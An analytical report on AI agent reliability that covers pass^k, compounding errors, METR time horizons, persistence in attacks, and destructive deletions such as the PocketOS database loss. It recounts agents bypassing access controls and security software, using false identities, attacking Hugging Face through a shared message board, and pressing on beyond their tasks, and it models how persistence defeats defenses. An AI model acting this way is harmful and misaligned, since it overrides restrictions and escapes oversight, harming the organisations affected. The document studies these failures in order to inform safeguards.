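|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Results varied in all models, including the newest |
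| Robustness | Reworded instructions, injected tool errors and changed data formats | Most models coped well with errors and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents afterwards how confident they were | Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, most often by getting a charge or refund wrong |

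Overall, 24 months of progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA.

The result depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p̂* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p̂* − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. It also scores 1 if it fails every time, because its outcomes are perfectly consistent.

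An agent that improves from no successes to four in five therefore gets a lower consistency score, although anyone would prefer the improved version. As models begin to solve tasks they used to fail every time, their consistency score can fall even while pass^k rises. The overall score also depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources in each run, which may not matter to someone who only needs the right answer. The overall score had little room to improve on tool errors and new formats, which most models already handled well.

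These choices probably make progress look slower than it would seem to a user, but they don't account for the gap. Rabanser and colleagues also found a wide difference between pass@k and pass^k, and CoworkerBench finds one too, in newer models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

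Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated why agents perform inconsistently on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 per cent in all ten.

In a related test, the agent succeeded in about 58 per cent of single runs. Its failures clustered on particular tasks, as in CoworkerBench. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on fewer than one task in a hundred.

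Some of this unreliability may come from the randomness in how a model picks its tokens. When the researchers made three smaller models always pick the most likely token, two became more reliable. One of these, OpenCUA, went from completing 12.5 per cent of tasks in all three runs to 18.0 per cent. But the third model, a Qwen model, fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent. Removing this randomness also doesn't remove variation in an agent's surroundings. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent.

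Unclear instructions were another cause. If someone asks for a chart "next to the table", an agent may reasonably put it on the left in one run and on the right in another, but a scoring program may accept only one. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what would count as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent. Claude and Kimi 2.5 also improved.

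GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt and clear instructions than with up to five retries and the original instructions. Retries worked better when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. With this feedback, GPT-5 completed 63.2 per cent of tasks in all three trials.

These improvements are larger than a real user could expect, because the researchers wrote the clarifications with access to the scoring programs. They also mean that some of the measured unreliability came from unclear instructions. An agent that makes a reasonable choice but is marked wrong has not made an error in the usual sense, although the user may still have to redo the work.

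Agents also choose different plans in different runs, and some plans are more fragile. The researchers summarised what had worked in earlier runs and gave the agent that summary as a plan. After two rounds, GPT-5's score for three successes rose from 57.6 to 65.1 per cent. Claude's score fell after the first round and mostly recovered after the second. The researchers suspect that their review tool missed changes Claude had made with code, so the tool's advice was incomplete.

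### How errors compound

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *H* steps is

*p*^*H*

At *p* = 0.99, the chance falls to 80 per cent after about 22 steps and to 50 per cent after about 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length of task that an agent can complete with probability *s*:

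*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding, often cited as a reason to doubt that agents can do long tasks, also magnifies small improvements. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent manage tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that agents never fix their mistakes, but they often do. Suppose an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they affect the result. Only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps then do lasting damage to the task, and its chance of success is

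[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]^*H*

As an example, the table uses the 70 per cent recovery rate that Shan and colleagues found for hallucinated commands. Agents probably repair a smaller share of the mistakes that produce no error message.

| Accuracy per step | Errors repaired | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 22 | 69 |
| 99% | 40% | 37 | 115 |
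| 99% | 70% | 74 | 231 |
| 99.9% | None | 223 | 693 |

The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that is hard only because it is long. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It did not have to plan, or to know anything beyond the list.

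All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have had about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69.

The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A long history reduced accuracy somewhat even when every answer in it was correct. Larger models mostly overcame that problem, but not the effect of errors. Sinha and colleagues think models treat their own mistakes as a pattern to continue, much as an agent in a loop continues a series of identical searches.

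When the first error does not ruin the task, later errors reduce the chance of success by making recovery less likely. In the table, the chance of success for an agent that repairs 70 per cent of its errors falls to 50 per cent after 231 steps. If the errors in its history cut that repair rate to 40 per cent, the chance falls to 50 per cent after 115 steps.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers. For models that did not reason, removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

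Most current agents reason before they act, so mistakes of this kind probably spread less than they did in older models. But an agent on a real task can't ignore its history, because that is its record of what it has done. Mythos 5 reasoned throughout its run and still held a false belief through hundreds of actions. The adding task also gave models no chance to correct themselves, so it provides little evidence of how often agents recover.

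### Time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing real tasks, because one agent may need ten commands where another needs fifty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80 per cent.

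A horizon describes the difficulty of a task rather than the time an agent spends on it, and agents usually work several times faster than people. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for a working day, since METR's tasks have clear goals and need little background knowledge.

Recent models have almost exceeded what the test can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The task set METR introduced in January included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

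On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful.

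The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. To succeed four times in five, GPT-5 therefore needed tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completed half the time. Today's best models have far longer horizons, but METR says that both horizons have grown at similar rates.

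Compounding alone would produce a smaller difference. Under the simple formula, the 50 per cent horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon, because that is the value of ln(0.5)/ln(0.8). This would put GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon at 44 minutes. The real figure is lower, probably because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

METR's results support this explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures clustered by task, as they did in CoworkerBench and OSWorld.

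Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Improving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

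METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a rough estimate of 30 seconds for its 99 per cent horizon, and the simple compounding formula gives about two minutes. Neither is a measurement, but although GPT-5 could complete two-hour tasks half the time, it was clearly dependable only on very short ones.

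The exact horizons are uncertain at every level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated growth rate changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double every horizon or cut it by more than half. The growth trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon estimate.

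### What the scores leave out

Like other success rates, pass^k doesn't measure how bad a failure is. In CoworkerBench, an agent that sends a report late and one that reveals a colleague's private information both fail the task.

Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately. They give each rule-breaking run a harm weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity, and calculate

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule) × (average harm when it happens)

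Even this score can hide a serious risk. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10 per cent of its runs scores 0.975, the same as one that does something very harmful in 2.5 per cent. The scores match because the weights treat a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, which would be far too little if the severe one destroyed a company's records. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could conceal rare disasters, and they recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate warning.

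A high success rate can also mislead, since an agent may pass a test in a way the test's designers would reject. METR searches for runs that exploit the scoring and has people review them before it calculates a horizon. OpenAI's ExploitGym setup apparently had no such review, so the flags that agents had worked out would have counted as successes.

The scores also come from a fixed number of separate attempts, so they don't cover an agent that keeps trying until something works, or a group of agents that learn from one another's failures. They measure only success at the assigned task. An ExploitGym run that ended before the agent submitted a flag would count as a failure, even if the agent had spent the run helping to break into Hugging Face.

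## How persistence makes up for a low success rate

An agent's chance of success depends on whether every step has to work or only one. Suppose an agent copies 100 receipts into a tax return and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. One mistake makes the return wrong, so the chance of a correct return is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Another agent tries 100 ideas for speeding up a slow program, each with only a 1 per cent chance of working. One good idea is enough, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

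A break-in has more in common with the slow program than with the tax return, because an intruder needs one way in and can abandon every attempt that fails. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

which is also the formula for pass@k. At *p* = 0.1 per cent a single try is almost hopeless, but 1,000 tries succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and 3,000 tries about 95 per cent. Most people would give up long before that. An agent can keep going for days.

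One of the Claude models that attacked real companies during Anthropic's security tests came close to this pattern. According to Android Authority, it scanned about 9,000 online targets and compromised one organisation before identifying the system as real and stopping. One in 9,000 isn't a success rate in the usual sense, since most of the scans were probably brief. But failing to get into thousands of targets didn't prevent the model from compromising one that had a weakness.

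### Getting through several stages

Most break-ins need several successes in a row, which should favour the defender. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each try at a stage has a 5 per cent chance of working. An agent that gets only one try at each stage has about a 3 in 10 million chance (0.05^5) of completing all five.

If the agent can try each stage up to 100 times, its chance of passing a stage is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent, and its chance of passing all five is about 97 per cent. Each try still has only a 5 per cent chance of success. On average the agent needs 20 tries per stage, or about 100 in total.

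This result depends on the agent keeping its progress. If every failure sent it back to the first stage, its chance of succeeding even once in 500 attempts would be only about 1 in 6,400. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept their progress by sharing it. Wijk and colleagues identified at least 5,855 files on the agents' message board, many of them tools or notes, so hundreds of other agents could build on one agent's success.

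The agent also has to recognise when it has succeeded. If it mistakes 5 per cent of its failures for successes and moves on, only about half of its apparent successes are real, and the chance that all five stages rest on real successes falls from 97 to about 3.5 per cent. A later failure may reveal the mistake and send the agent back, but it then needs more tries. Some steps need no judgement, such as testing whether a stolen password opens an account.

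Persistence also requires that failures leave agents able to keep trying. Crashing its own run is about the worst failure an agent can have, but a group can keep working after losing a member this way. In July, a coordinating agent assigned others to recruit agents that had little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might end their runs. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently because of one such experiment. Another agent warned the rest not to repeat it, and the work continued.

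Finally, nobody may step in during the hundred or so tries that the agent needs.

### Closed routes

The formula treats each try as independent, with the same chance of success, but an agent's tries tend to resemble one another. Suppose that at each stage there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent's approach cannot work, and that otherwise each try succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A single try still succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average. But 100 tries now get the agent through a stage only half the time, and through all five stages about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent if the tries were independent.

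Trying different routes helps more than repeating one. If the agent splits its 100 tries equally among five such routes at each stage, and each route is open or closed independently of the others, its chance of completing all five stages rises to about 75 per cent.

Real failures seem to be related in this way, since failures in CoworkerBench and OSWorld clustered on particular tasks. Treating tries as independent therefore overestimates the chance that an agent repeating one method will eventually succeed.

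The July agents also ran into barriers they apparently could not get past. Dozens of them worked for days on a plan to swap easier targets into their tests. They completed every step except the last, and Wijk and colleagues think the plan may have been impossible from the start. Agents also tried repeatedly to make their environments reset, but the investigators found no sign that any of them had succeeded by 13 July.

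A group has some advantages over a lone agent. Hundreds of agents running on the same model probably have similar ideas, but these agents had different tasks and could read about routes that others had already ruled out. An attempt that uses what earlier failures revealed can be more likely to succeed than the one before it, and the formula then underestimates the agents' overall chance of success.

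### Alarms

Each failed try may also lead someone to notice the agent and shut it down for good. The table shows how a small chance of this happening after each failure affects the five-stage attack, with up to 100 tries at each stage and a 5 per cent chance of success per try.

| Chance that a failed try leads to a shutdown | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 0.1% | 89% |
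| 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 3.5% |

A shutdown risk of 1 per cent per failure more than halves the agent's chance of success because the agent fails so often. With the same risk per failure, an agent that had a 50 per cent chance per try would complete all five stages about 95 per cent of the time. Frequent failures give defenders more chances to react, so they will have fewer chances as agents improve.

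An alert makes an agent less likely to succeed only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let its test run continue after the alert of 27 June. At Anthropic, the earliest incident disclosed in July dated back to April, but the company did not begin reviewing its transcripts until 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that same day.

### Impossible tasks and a persistent model

This matters only if an agent keeps trying, and in the July intrusion both the tasks and the main model made that more likely. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, but it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is usable.

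An agent with an impossible task has no solution at which it can stop, and the investigators think this drove agents to explore widely for ways to cheat. The agent that founded the main message board had concluded that its assigned bug could not lead to the flag, but it asked other agents for ideas instead of ending its run.

The agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was not part of the task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. The investigators found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out.

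Nearly all the agents involved ran on what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". This could be because the model's trained persistence caused the attack, or because OpenAI launched more runs with that model. The published accounts don't give the number of runs for each model, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model did not need this persistence training to take part.

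### Instructions to keep going

Developers also encourage persistence in ordinary prompts. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, the security company Irregular built a simulated company and gave agents three routine office jobs. No prompt mentioned hacking, but some contained phrases that developers commonly use, such as "in case of an error, analyze it and find a way to proceed".

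In the first job, a lead agent asked an analyst agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The wiki blocked the request, but the lead agent kept demanding another approach until the analyst bypassed the access control. Nobody had told either agent to bypass it. The lead agent had been instructed to persist, and it applied that instruction to the analyst too.

In the second job, which involved a backup server, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malicious, and the server's security software blocked it. The agent first failed to switch the software off, then found an administrator's password and succeeded. In the third job, a user asked two agents to draft a social media post containing login details. The reviewing agent objected at first, but the writing agent argued that management had approved the post and that failure would cost the company money. The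 reviewer gave in, and the agents got the login details past a filter that had blocked them.

Irregular thinks that instructions urging the agents on contributed to this behaviour, along with broad access to tools, obstacles that resembled security puzzles, and pressure between agents. In its summary, Irregular gives the frequency only as "a meaningful fraction of runs" and does not separate the effect of the instructions from the other causes. The tests show that ordinary prompts can produce this behaviour, but not how much rarer it would be with calmer prompts.

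### Agents on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents running on seven models had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each affected run involved only one model, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

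These runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The agent also left public notes and accounts for others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them, so progress passed from one run to the next without a message board inside AISI's systems.

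AISI lists persistence first among the causes. It also found that a faulty prompt led agents in several runs to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent behaved the same way despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was affecting real people.

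The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases this was due to people's vigilance and the margin was narrow.

Security tests encourage agents to look for ways around obstacles, so they may overstate how readily agents do so elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers tests of ordinary real-world tasks. In October, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction, such as a fee for some data or a limit in one of its own tools, instead of stopping.

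Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier security incidents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic reported neither the number of cases nor the share of runs that contained one. Anthropic was also looking for unintended actions, so its search would have missed runs in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. "Most" therefore refers only to the cases Anthropic found, and Claude may stop at the great majority of restrictions it meets.

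### Why developers want persistence

Irregular notes that developers use instructions that urge agents on because they raise completion rates. Shan and colleagues found that agents correct most of their failed hallucinated commands by trying again, so an agent that gave up at the first error message would be of little use to a programmer.

The conditions that help an intruder also hold when an agent fixes a bug. Each improvement stays in the code, the tests show when a fix works, a failed test wastes only a few seconds, and the programmer would rather not be interrupted. Changing these conditions to hinder an attack would also make it harder for the agent to fix the bug.

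An agent that attempts a fifth fix is still doing what the programmer asked. One that looks for a way around an "access denied" message has gone beyond its task, although both are following an instruction to find a way to proceed. Irregular observes that an ordinary employee would stop at such a message, whereas a security researcher would investigate, and that agents often respond like the researcher. A prompt that encourages persistence needs to help the agent distinguish faults it should fix from deliberate restrictions it should respect.

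### Budgets

A budget limits how long an agent can keep trying, usually by capping its time, tokens or tool calls. The effect of a cap is easiest to see by counting tries. The table compares the five-stage attack with a routine five-stage job in which each try has a 50% chance of working.

| Tries allowed at each stage | Attack succeeds (5% per try) | Routine job succeeds (50% per try) |
|---|---|---|
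| 1 | 0.00003% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 97% | over 99.9% |

A limit of ten tries barely affects the routine job and makes the attack fail 99 times in 100. But it would also stop legitimate work that is unlikely to succeed on any one try, such as searching for a rare bug. A harness that caps only total tool calls is less selective, because the agent can use most of them on a single obstacle.

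The limit has to apply to the combined tries of all the agents that share the work. Ten agents with ten tries each have the same 97 per cent chance of succeeding as one agent with a hundred, if they pass on their progress. In July, some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days, and agents with small budgets could use the board to pass their findings to them.

Budgets can also encourage risk-taking near the end of a run. Agents with little budget left had less to lose, so they were the preferred volunteers for risky experiments on the board. An agent with a capped budget may therefore behave differently in its last hour than in its first.

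The unexplained mass stop of 12 July was the closest thing to a test of a cap. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterward, but the stop was probably not the only cause, because the agents had also found little that helped them with the scoring.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ends or pauses a run when a specified event occurs, even if budget remains. Irregular recommends explicit rules for when an agent encounters a permission limit, a security control or sensitive data, but its summary does not measure how well they work.

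Written rules have a mixed record. ExploitGym instructed agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get round it. They were more obedient in at least one case when the refusal was immediate and specific. An agent asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first dropped it. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the limits worked much better immediately before an action than a few turns earlier.

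The harness can enforce a rule without relying on the agent to follow it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when agents aggressively probe a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because an agent that is only blocked can try again.

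According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case described in the October report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, so the result does not show how many unfamiliar ones the tools would catch or how often they would interrupt acceptable work. Anthropic is keeping live internet access off in its internal evaluations until it can confirm the tools are reliable.

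### Reporting a task as impossible

Budgets and stopping rules force an agent to stop. An agent could also end a hopeless search itself if "this task is impossible" were an acceptable answer.

Failed tries are evidence for that answer. If a share *u* of tasks is impossible, and each try at a possible task succeeds with probability *p*, then after *n* failures the chance that the task is impossible is

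*u* / [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose 35 per cent of tasks are impossible (*u*), the middle of the estimate for ExploitGym, and each attempt at a possible task has a 5 per cent chance of success (*p*). After 20 failures, the chance that a task is impossible is 60 per cent. It rises to 87 per cent after 50 failures and 99 per cent after 100. If only 1 per cent of tasks are impossible, the chance is 63 per cent even after 100 failures. The same number of retries can therefore be sensible on a well-checked set of tasks and pointless on one with many broken tasks.

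Anthropic reported in September that Claude had tried to end the task in some of the security incidents it reviewed. In one of them, according to SecurityWeek, the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task after determining that it could not reach its target, and Anthropic was less worried about that incident largely for this reason. The repeated attempts suggest that the first one did not end the run.

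An agent also needs someone to report to. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered warning a person about the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, and none of them warned anyone. One recognised a serious security breach and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." The agents did not look for a way to reach anyone, so a reporting channel would have to be among the tools they already had.

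Some reports that a task is impossible would be wrong, as the agents in AISI's tests were when the faulty prompt misled them. A person or a second system should check each claim, and AISI now plans to check in advance that agents can solve each task by the intended route. An agent trained to raise its score has no reason to report honestly that a task is impossible if the report scores zero like any other failure, but it has a reason to give up on anything hard if the report gets full marks without being checked.

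## When a single wrong action does lasting damage

An agent trying to break into a company may fail hundreds of times before an attempt works, but an agent in ordinary use can do lasting damage with its first mistake. Most mistakes still do little harm. The harmful ones happen when an agent has enough access to act on a false belief and nobody can reverse the result.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

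On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while most of the recent data was still missing. The hosting company, Railway, gave its version after recovering the data, in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts largely agree on what the agent did, but not on why it was able to do it.

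The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It found that some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk rented from Railway.

The agent needed access to do this, so it searched for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane says he didn't know it could also delete live data.

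The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. The request was correctly written and the token was valid, so Railway's software carried it out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, it took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. The agent could plausibly have held that false belief, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. The model wrote its explanation after the deletion, and such accounts can mislead, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. The deletion request is firmer evidence because Crane and Railway both published it.

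The backups seemed to have gone too. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

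The data turned out to be recoverable. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses a data centre. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen, and says that PocketOS got all its data back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane has also said the data was restored. The deletion was therefore reversible, but nothing the agent had checked gave it reason to think so, and the rental companies still lost a day to emergency work.

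### Other losses and a false alarm

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website within ten minutes. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used a tool from Prisma that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a spare database that it can empty and rebuild, but the agent gave it the live one.

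The tool reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that did not include them. The agent may have misidentified the live database as a disposable one, or failed to predict that the tool would empty it. Backups and other sources saved much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site. This account comes only from this one user.

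TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the September case also comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something", 2026) explains that the copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

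The agent wrongly assumed that everything that appeared inside the old copy belonged to that copy. It also had access to the rest of the disk, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without an additional Linux component. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project. The agent warned the developer only after the script had finished. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the project's file history was unrecoverable. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

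One widely reported deletion blamed on an AI agent was probably caused by human error. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet's unnamed sources that an agent had deleted a finished season of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge* after the production company let it into the server. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was responsible and no AI was involved.

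A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the season, but TV4 had to move the launch to 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, but nobody has publicly put their name to the original claim. If TV4 is right, the false belief and the permission were a person's, and the case shouldn't be counted as an agent failure.

The false tip to the police was harder to take back, though it destroyed nothing. In an Anthropic test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a statement that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

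Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The agent's mistaken belief is less clear in this case, but the agent acted as if the form were a practice exercise, even though a detective might have read the answer.

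The agent had no way to recall the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip went into police records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police said they had not passed it on for investigation, so it probably misled nobody. This is the best supported of these incidents, because both Anthropic and the police confirmed it.

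### Why average success rates hide the risk

According to SC Media UK, the agent in the September case completed most of its other jobs, so in a success rate the lost project would be just one failure among several successes.

Suppose agent A fails in 10 per cent of sessions and wastes £5 of someone's time on each failure. Agent B wastes £5 in only 2 per cent of sessions, but in one session in 5,000 it also destroys data worth £100,000. Agent B succeeds almost 98 per cent of the time and A only 90 per cent. But the average loss per session is

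A: 0.10 × £5 = £0.50

B: 0.02 × £5 + £100,000/5,000 = £20.10

so the agent with the better success rate costs about 40 times as much in failures.

If *p* is the chance of a destructive error in a single session, the chance of at least one such error in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for an intruder's repeated tries.

| Rate of destructive errors | Sessions | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one |
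|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 86% |

If an agent makes one destructive error in every 5,000 sessions, 10,000 sessions will produce two on average. If a newer model makes these errors a tenth as often, the chance that someone who runs 1,000 sessions a year will have at least one falls from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. But if people also use the newer model ten times as much, it will still cause two errors in total, so news reports of such errors can continue at a steady rate while models improve.

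Ordinary benchmarks are too small to reliably detect an error that occurs once in 5,000 sessions. A test of 300 runs, the size of CoworkerBench for one model, has only a 6 per cent chance of including such an error. If it finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. It would take about 15,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

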